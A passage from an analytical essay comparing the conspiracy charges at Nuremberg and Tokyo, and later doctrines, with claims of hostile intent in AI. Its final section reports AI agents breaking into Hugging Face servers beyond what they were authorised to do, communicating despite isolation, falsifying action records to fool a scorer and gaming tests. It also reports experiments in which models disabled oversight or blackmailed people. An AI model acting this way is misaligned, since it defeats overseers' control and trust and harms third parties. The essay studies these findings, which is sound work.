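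This answer is convincing about the atrocities, but less so about the wars. Pal argued that Japan could claim self-defence in Manchuria by the standards of the time, and he put most of the blame for the war of 1941 on American diplomacy. The nationalists were exaggerating views he did hold. The historian Ienaga Saburō recognised this in 1967, when he criticised both the nationalists' use of Pal's dissent and the dissent itself, which he thought anti-communism had distorted.

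### The convictions without Count 1

Totani notes that the Tokyo majority upheld eight of the 36 counts of crimes against peace. One was Count 1, the conspiracy charge, and the other seven concerned the waging of particular wars. Ōshima and Shiratori were convicted only on Count 1, so without it the court would have had to free them. Its 22 convictions for waging aggressive war and Matsui's conviction for war crimes would have stood.

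To convict a man of waging an aggressive war, the judges had to find that the war was aggressive, that he knew this and that he took a significant part in it. They did not have to find that anyone had planned it in 1928. A cabinet that chose war in November 1941 after days of argument was as responsible for the attack as one that followed a plan made years earlier. The counts on waging war also distinguished between the defendants better than Count 1 did. On those counts, the judges convicted Araki, Hashimoto, Hirota and Minami only for the war against China, which fits what historians have found about their careers.

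Removing Count 1 might still have affected the sentences. The judges gave each man a single sentence for all his convictions, so nobody can tell how much of Hashimoto's life term was for the conspiracy. The conspiracy count probably made no difference to the seven death sentences, which Totani thinks the court reserved for war crimes. Webb had advised against executing anyone for aggression alone.

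Pal's legal objection, that aggressive war was not yet a crime, would have had a much larger effect. Accepting it would also have overturned all 22 convictions for waging aggressive war. Only the ten men convicted of war crimes, including the seven who were hanged, would still have been guilty. But the objection is about international law before 1945, so it would apply equally if historians had found a signed plan for every war from Mukden to Pearl Harbor.

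Even if a conviction can stand without Count 1, the reasoning behind it may be poor. In their legal study of the trial, *The Tokyo War Crimes Tribunal* (2018), Cohen and Totani call the majority judgment "poorly argued and poorly written". They think Webb's unpublished draft justified the convictions far better. Webb went through the evidence on both sides and gave reasons for his verdict on each count against each man, while the majority often dealt with a defendant in a page or two.

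Webb wrote the draft because he could not agree with his colleagues on the law or on how to establish the facts, according to *Webb Draft Judgment*, a University of Hawaii page about the document. He withdrew it, saying the two judgments were in most matters "to the same effect", which the page calls a missed opportunity. If the court had adopted Webb's method, its critics would have had to dispute the evidence against each defendant, and disproving the plot would have helped them much less.

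Cohen and Totani also consider Pal's legal reasoning weak, and think his admirers value it less than his opposition to colonialism. They choose to judge everyone by the trial record alone and take no position on the causes of the war. Their praise for Webb's draft therefore shows that a judge could have defended the convictions on the evidence in court, but not that Webb had the history right. He had not seen Sugiyama's notes or the army staff's diary either.

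### The later American trials at Nuremberg

While the Tokyo trial was still going on, American judges at Nuremberg were convicting people of atrocities without a separate crime of conspiracy. Between 1946 and 1949 they held twelve further trials, of doctors, judges, generals, officials and businessmen. Prosecutors opened several indictments with a charge of conspiracy to commit war crimes and crimes against humanity. In July 1947 judges from the different courtrooms heard argument on the charge together and declined to try it as a separate offence, because neither the Nuremberg charter nor the occupation law governing their courts had made it one.

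The prosecutors lost little by this. The occupation law also covered anyone who ordered or abetted a crime, took "a consenting part" in it, or was connected with plans that involved committing it. In the doctors' trial, the judges convicted 16 of 23 defendants, mostly for their part in experiments on prisoners. The judges in the trial of Nazi lawyers sentenced Oswald Rothaug to life in prison. As presiding judge of a court in Nuremberg, he had sentenced Leo Katzenberger, an elderly Jewish merchant, to death in 1942 over an alleged affair with a young German woman. Rothaug's conduct in court was enough to connect him to the persecution of the Jews, so the judges did not need to show that he had agreed on anything with Himmler.

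Conspiracy to wage aggressive war was still a crime under the occupation law, but the prosecutors won no convictions for it. The judges in the Krupp trial dismissed the charge once the prosecution had presented its evidence. The judges in the I.G. Farben trial acquitted the directors of it at the end of the trial, finding that the men had followed Hitler's policy without helping to make it and that the prosecutors had not proved they knew of his plans for war. The courts did convict 11 of the 12 Krupp defendants and 13 of the 23 I.G. Farben defendants of using slave labour, plundering occupied countries or both.

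In the trial of senior officials, which ended in 1949, the judges also dismissed the conspiracy charge but convicted five men of crimes against peace. They later reversed two convictions. The other three men, including Hans Lammers, the head of Hitler's chancellery, had helped prepare particular invasions.

Lawmakers made an exception for genocide, and it would probably have covered Bernard's example of the scientist and the general. On 9 December 1948, less than a month after the Tokyo verdicts, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention, which made conspiracy to commit genocide a crime in itself. Fifty years later Jean Kambanda, Rwanda's prime minister during the genocide there, pleaded guilty to that crime.

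### Joint criminal enterprise

In the 1990s the United Nations set up a court in The Hague to try crimes from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Its statute included no general crime of conspiracy. The judges still had to deal with group violence, in which witnesses often could not tell who had fired.

Their main answer came in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb café owner. In June 1992 he went with a group of armed men into the village of Jaskići, where they beat the male villagers and took most of them away. Five men were found dead afterwards. In 1997 the trial judges acquitted Tadić of the murders because the evidence did not connect him with the killing. In July 1999 the appeal judges convicted him. They found that he had joined a common plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region through inhumane acts, that killings were a foreseeable result, and that he had knowingly taken that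 risk.

The appeal judges derived this rule, now known as joint criminal enterprise, mainly from trials held after the Second World War. They divided it into three forms:

- **Basic:** everyone in the group intends the crime, and each person contributes to it. If several men agree to kill a prisoner, the one who holds the door is guilty of the murder too.
- **Systemic:** people run a system of ill-treatment, such as a concentration camp. A guard is responsible for the abuse if he knows what the system is for and means to further it.
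- **Extended:** one member commits a crime that the group had not agreed on. The others are guilty of it if it was a foreseeable result of the plan and they willingly took the risk.

Unlike conspiracy, which is a separate crime, joint criminal enterprise is only a mode of liability. If Tadić's group had planned the attack on Jaskići but not carried it out, the judges could not have convicted him under this rule.

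Critics think the difference is small in practice. The extended form is close to an American rule that makes a conspirator liable for his partners' foreseeable crimes, and it can make a man guilty of a murder he did not want. The statute of the Yugoslav court did not mention joint criminal enterprise, but the judges treated it as a way of having "committed" a crime. Prosecutors came to rely on it so heavily that lawyers joked its initials stood for "just convict everyone". In 2010 judges at the court for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia refused to apply the extended form because they did not think it had been part of international law in the 1970s.

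A very large alleged plan can also cause the same trouble as in Tokyo. Prosecutors in The Hague accused Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president, of crimes in Croatia, Bosnia and Kosovo over most of a decade. The trial judges thought the Kosovo charges were too separate to try with the others. In 2002 the appeal judges allowed a single trial, accepting the prosecutors' argument that all the charges could belong to one scheme to control the areas claimed for a Serbian state. Milošević died in 2006, before the judges could decide whether that scheme had existed.

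The critics are right that a common purpose, if defined broadly enough, can function much like a conspiracy charge. But prosecutors must still prove a crime and show what the defendant contributed to it. The extended form of common-purpose liability is much harder to defend than the basic one, because foreseeing that someone may commit murder is different from joining him in it.

### The conspiracy charge at Guantánamo Bay

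The United States revived conspiracy as a war crime after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its military commissions at the American naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, charged Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, with conspiring with al-Qaeda to attack civilians. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Supreme Court ruled that the commissions were unlawful as they then stood. Four of the justices also concluded that conspiracy was not an offence against the law of war, partly because the Nuremberg judges had refused to recognise conspiracy to commit war crimes. Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote would have made that conclusion part of the court's ruling, thought it unnecessary to decide the point.

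Congress then passed a law that listed conspiracy among the crimes a commission could try. In 2008 a commission acquitted Hamdan of conspiracy and convicted him of providing material support for terrorism. An appeals court threw out that conviction in 2012, because material support had not been a war crime when he gave it.

An American military commission convicted Ali al Bahlul, who made propaganda for bin Laden, of conspiracy in 2008 and sentenced him to life. On appeal, the government conceded that international law did not treat conspiracy as a war crime, but argued that American military courts had punished it since the Civil War. In 2016 the federal appeal court in Washington upheld the conviction by six votes to three, though the six judges did not all give the same reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the conviction stands under American law. It is poor evidence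 that conspiracy is a war crime under international law, because the government itself conceded that it was not.

### Aggression as a leader's crime

The member states of the International Criminal Court, the permanent court in The Hague, agreed on a definition of aggression in 2010 and gave the court power to apply it from July 2018. The crime is the planning, preparation, initiation or execution of an act of aggression that, by its character, gravity and scale, is a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter. Only a person who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The drafters kept the Nuremberg charter's list of acts, from planning to waging a war, but dropped its reference to a common plan or conspiracy.

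The restriction to leaders is narrower than the rule in some earlier trials. In 1948 the American judges who tried Germany's field commanders asked whether a man had the power to "shape or influence" policy. The Tokyo majority applied a similar test, according to *The Tokyo International Military Tribunal*, a guest post on a University of Sydney blog about Japanese law. The post says the main Nuremberg trial instead required control or direction. That is doubtful, because the Nuremberg judges convicted Rosenberg, who had promoted the attack on Norway but had no power to order it.

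The International Criminal Court cannot try Russian leaders for invading Ukraine, because Russia is not a member and the court's rules on aggression exclude nationals of non-member states. Ukraine and the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, therefore agreed in June 2025 to create a special tribunal. The agreement traces individual responsibility for crimes against peace to the Nuremberg charter.

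The tribunal's statute, reprinted in *Agreement Between the Council of Europe and Ukraine* (2026), defines aggression in almost the same way. It covers leaders who "planned, instigated, ordered or committed" the crime or attempted to, and it does not list conspiracy. Prosecutors will probably still look for a way to charge a group. The Yugoslav court's judges read joint criminal enterprise into "committed", and the new tribunal's judges could try to do the same. Every member they convicted would still have to be a leader in the required sense. Ukraine's own criminal code has long included conspiracy to wage aggressive war. Zubova (2026), in *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*, reports that Ukrainian courts have since refined the crime's definition and scope to bring it into line with international law.

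As of late November 2026 the tribunal could not yet try anyone. Thirty-six states and the European Union had backed its creation in May (Anderson 2026, *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"*). The Netherlands agreed to host it. Nine countries had completed their domestic procedures before Ukraine's parliament voted to join the tribunal's governing committee on 25 November, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*. Ukraine's foreign minister said that at least six more ratifications were needed and that he wanted 2027 to be the "year of justice". In the first phase, officials will choose judges and adopt rules of procedure but will not start prosecutions.

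Vladimir Putin's position is a further obstacle. The introductory note to the reprinted statute treats the clause on official position as removing a head of state's immunity. But the clause provides that holding office does not relieve a person of criminal responsibility, which is different from letting a court try a sitting president. *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that his immunity prevents a trial for now, though investigators can still build a case. Under the statute, an amnesty cannot block a prosecution.

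### A minister who stays in office

Suppose a finance minister joins the Japanese cabinet in June 1937. The next month he approves money and reinforcements for China, although local commanders have just agreed to a ceasefire. In November 1941 he argues against attacking the Western powers and loses, but he stays in office and finances the war. His career resembles that of Kaya Okinori, who was finance minister in 1937 and, after leaving the post, again in 1941. The Tokyo judges sentenced Kaya to life imprisonment.

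| Rule | War in China | War with the Western powers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo majority's Count 1 | Guilty of the whole conspiracy once he knows of the policy and furthers it | The same conviction covers it, despite his objections |
| Nuremberg's Count One | Guilty only if he knowingly joined a concrete plan | Probably guilty from November 1941, when he knew the plan and helped carry it out |
| Waging aggressive war | Probably guilty, because he knowingly paid for it | Probably guilty, because he did the same again |
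| Joint criminal enterprise | Guilty of atrocities only if he joined a common criminal purpose and contributed to it | The same |
| International Criminal Court's definition | Guilty only if he could effectively control or direct the state's action | The same, and he must have helped prepare or carry out the attack |

The minister's opposition in 1941 would not protect him under the Nuremberg rules if he then helped with the war. Raeder had argued against invading the Soviet Union, but the judges noted that he let the navy attack Soviet submarines six days before the invasion, once Hitler had decided on it. Röling would have been more lenient towards a minister who stayed in office to prevent or end a war. That defence would be weak if the minister had gone back to raising money after December 1941, but stronger if he had kept pressing for peace.

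Under the modern definition, the argument would be about how much power the finance minister had. Japanese cabinets needed unanimity, so he could have brought the government down by refusing to agree. A prosecutor could call that effective control, while the defence would answer that the army would have found another minister, as it had found other cabinets. An education minister who had also spoken against the war and had no part in running it would have a much better chance of acquittal.

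Apart from the conspiracy charge in Count 1, the Tokyo majority held that a cabinet member who learned that Japanese troops were mistreating prisoners, and could not stop it, had to resign or accept responsibility for what happened next. Totani notes that the judges convicted only three former cabinet members on such grounds, Hirota, Koiso and Shigemitsu, and acquitted many others. The rule has nonetheless lasted longer than Count 1. In 1998 the United Nations court for Rwanda cited Hirota's conviction over Nanjing as authority for holding civilians responsible for breaches of the laws of war.

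Suppose the minister had resigned in November 1941 to avoid attacking the Western powers. He would not have waged war against them, and he would have had no duty to protect prisoners taken after he left. But under the Tokyo majority's rule he would still have been guilty on Count 1, as Hirota was, of a conspiracy that included the attack.

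## Claims of hostile intent in AI systems

When an AI system does harm, investigators face much the same question as the Tokyo judges: whether a series of harmful acts came from one hidden aim. No published work appears to have compared claims of hostile intent in AI with the conspiracy charges at Nuremberg and Tokyo, so critics have not tested the argument made here. Writers on AI usually draw on other history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay of January 2026, likens a far more capable AI to the British settlers who seized land in Australia and treated Aboriginal values as negligible. That analogy concerns what a stronger party might do to a weaker one, while the trials are more useful for the narrower problem of how much anyone can infer about an aim from a record of conduct.

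### Scheming and other explanations

Most of the systems in dispute are agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands and work through tasks in many steps. An agent is scheming if it pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides those aims from them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a particularly worrying form, in which a system performs well in training in order to gain power later. He argued that if this is a good strategy for gaining power, systems with very different goals would have a reason to adopt it. He put the chance of such scheming at 25%, assuming developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme.

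If Carlsmith is right, a schemer and an honest system could behave alike in training, so developers could not tell them apart by their good behaviour there. The Tokyo majority's theory had a similar weakness, because the judges could fit both aggression and restraint into the plot. The claim of scheming may still be true, but its supporters need evidence that would look different if the claim were false.

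Harmful conduct can have causes other than hostile intent. Developers often train models by rewarding high scores, and a model may learn to raise its score in a way nobody wanted, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing the program. It may also be confused and do something different on each attempt, or pursue the immediate task with too little regard for anything else. According to Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), AI systems already cause harm by "optimizing exactly as instructed". A system that aims only to finish its current task can still lie and break rules if that helps, so a single deception does not prove a larger plan.

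### Chimpanzees and chatbots

Experimenters have produced some alarming behaviour in AI models. In one study, they told models to make public transport more efficient and that nothing else mattered, then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to protect that goal. In another study, a model working for a fictional company blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair. When researchers set OpenAI's o3 model to play chess against a much stronger program, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

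Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, but its longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. When he later studied recordings of its lessons, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

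Summerfield and his co-authors, who worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, found similar faults in the research on scheming. Many papers relied on striking anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker online and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing for the model.

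Other studies lacked a proper comparison. In an experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the model gave wrong answers after researchers had instructed it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also suspected that menacing cover stories made ordinary behaviour look sinister, as when a model has to choose between completing its task and shutting itself down. They suggested testing the same conflict in a harmless setting, with a model told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another was better.

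These criticisms are strongest against experiments in which researchers gave the model a goal and left only an unethical way to reach it. The Nuremberg judges were deciding whether Jodl was responsible, so carrying out someone else's plan did not excuse him. Researchers studying scheming want to know where the aim came from, so it matters much more to them whether the model was given its goal.

The critics accepted that training could produce unwanted goals and that models could learn deception from human writing, and they did not claim to have shown that models never scheme. They called for better experiments because they took the danger seriously. They thought the chess result justified the claim about o3, but not the same claim about DeepSeek's R1, which tried to rewrite the board in only 8% of games. The models they discussed dated from 2025 or earlier, so their review provides little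 evidence about how often more capable systems scheme.

### Consistent errors and random ones

If a model has a hidden aim, its failures might be expected to point in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' errors were. They usually ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

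Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1.

Suppose an agent writes a program that must pass one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and it passes nine times in ten. Its average score is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 90% of the total error of 0.10, so the error-incoherence is 90%. An agent that fails every time has an error-incoherence of zero. Error-incoherence therefore measures how inconsistent the failures are, and an agent that rarely fails can have a high figure.

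The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones but had more inconsistent errors, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

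Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against assuming that every failure has a purpose. But their tasks had clear targets, and they believed that what developers had rewarded closely matched what developers wanted. They warned that consistent errors could dominate where developers had specified the goal badly.

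Their measure also does not directly test for a hidden aim. A model may give the same wrong answer every time because it has learned something false. And an agent with a fixed aim may vary its methods, as Hitler did when he changed his targets and allies while still wanting land in the East. To detect such an aim, researchers would have to follow what an agent was trying to achieve across many situations.

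### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness, which means many agents had an impossible task.

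Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

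The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which gave the investigators a kind of evidence that historians rarely get. METR describes the agents as believing, hoping and volunteering. Summerfield's team would object to some of those verbs, and other researchers dispute whether written reasoning faithfully reflects how a model reaches a decision. Here, though, the agents' actions usually matched what they wrote. The four claims that people treated as one at the trials can therefore be examined separately.

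The attack was deliberate, at least in the sense that the agents often recognised in their written reasoning that it was unauthorised. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task's scope but justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found no agent that concluded the intrusion was an intended part of the test. At most six considered telling a human about the agents' misconduct, and none tried to.

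The agents planned parts of the attack, but mostly only hours ahead. On 9 July one of them noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help and asked the others about getting access. Early on 11 July another found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and several began assigning the rest to different parts of the attack. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that had organised much of the earlier work had not made Hugging Face a priority, though it gave some orders once the attack was under way.

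An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive. The investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
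| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Orders from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents did most of this to avoid being failed for cheating. They had quickly worked out what the hidden flags were, but they expected the scoring program to check the record of their actions. They therefore tried to understand the program, deceive it or tamper with it, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

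Whether a single plan covered all of this depends on how broadly the plan is described. The agents had a common project to cheat the test, and the attack became part of it, much as the Nazis' plan, according to the Nuremberg indictment, "came to embrace" further crimes. But there is no sign that the agents had decided to break into Hugging Face when they began to cooperate. The attack fits the pattern of improvised aggression within that project.

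The evidence of agreement is much better than it was for Count 1 in Tokyo. The agent that started the message board sent its notes to a later agent with the same task and far more computing time left, and the later agent continued the work. The Tokyo prosecutors had no documented handover of this kind. Some agents also ran experiments to get results that might help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this cooperation without any shared hostility to people.

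Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Saying that "OpenAI's agents" planned the attack obscures these differences, just as saying "Japan decided" obscures the disagreements within its government.

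Concealment is the best argument for calling the incident scheming. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scoring program. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people, although some agents gave malicious files innocent-looking descriptions. Developers depend on scores and records to see what their agents are doing, so a critic could fairly say that fooling the scoring program also deceives the developers, and that the incident therefore meets the definition of scheming. The concealment is much weaker evidence that the agents sought lasting power or meant to harm anyone.

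The agents' persistence also counts against a simple reading of the "hot mess" study. They had false beliefs and sometimes interfered with each other, but hundreds of them pursued an unwanted goal for several days. This looks more like the result of the badly specified goals that Hägele's team warned about than a series of random errors.

METR's inquiry covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July and left out similar message boards that agents had used during training since May, as well as a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators therefore could not say whether one aim connected all these events. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although about 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

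### Precaution and proof

Evidence that an agent is scheming can be strong enough to justify a precaution even when it is far too weak to support a finding of fact. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the agent were hostile. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the chance of hostility is above 1%. Carlsmith's figure of 25% would easily justify the expense, but no criminal court should convict anyone on a 25% chance of guilt.

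In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. A reader replied that the system might just be trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator could help it do so. Both could be right, because an agent that will break into another company's servers to pass a test is dangerous whatever its further aims. Developers would be reckless to wait for proof of hostility before restraining it.

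The 1930s also show the danger of dismissing statements of hostile intent too readily. Many foreign politicians treated Hitler's writings about land in the East as rhetoric that he would moderate in office. In September 1938 he said that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and less than six months later his troops were in Prague. Researchers could make a mistake similar to those politicians' if they dismissed every threatening statement by an AI system as role play.

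The agents at Hugging Face mostly wrote about the scoring program, so their stated aims, taken seriously, are better evidence of a local goal than of a plan to seize power. But two-thirds of the agents in the motives sample were also interested in obtaining computing resources or credentials. As with Japan's search for security, a limited aim can lead to repeated expansion if each step creates a reason for the next.

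War between AI and humanity could also begin without an AI system having planned or wanted it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that failures of information and commitment are especially likely in such a conflict. Each side might misjudge the other's strength, partly because people find AI systems hard to measure and interpret. Each might also be unable to make promises that the other could trust.

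A developer who treats a precautionary assumption of scheming as an established fact may choose the wrong remedy for an AI system's misconduct. If agents cheat because their tasks are impossible, developers can remove those tasks. If errors are random, developers can compare several attempts before acting on any of them, although this helps little once an agent has done something irreversible. If a model is hiding an aim, punishing the misconduct it reveals may teach it to hide better. Summerfield's team described a study in which monitored models seemed to learn to keep their cheating out of their written reasoning.

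### Limits of the comparison

The comparison with the trials is weakest on motive. Historians can interpret a minister's conduct using what they know of ambition, fear and shame, but that knowledge may be a poor guide to an AI system. An agent that gives up its chance of passing to help the others might look heroic or fanatical, but it may only be repeating a habit of cooperation from its training, in language learned from human writing. Summerfield's team compared a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance reveals little about how he behaves off stage.

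Agreement among AI systems is also harder to interpret than agreement among people. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal OpenAI model, so they might have acted alike even without communicating. The messages show that they did coordinate, but similar reasoning by copies of one model is much weaker evidence of a shared decision than similar reasoning by people with different backgrounds.

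Researchers can run a model again under changed conditions, whereas historians cannot replay 1931 with a stricter cabinet in Tokyo. Developers could give agents the same ExploitGym tasks and tell them truthfully how the scoring works. If the agents stopped looking for outside help, that would support the explanation that they had attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scoring program. That explanation would look much weaker if they still broke into other companies' systems. Developers could also vary whether the tasks were possible and whether the agents could communicate.

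Such tests would leave some questions open, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and the original attack involved a very large number of agents running at once. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants full inquiries to examine whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct. The August investigation covered neither question. The investigators also could not run new tests on the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
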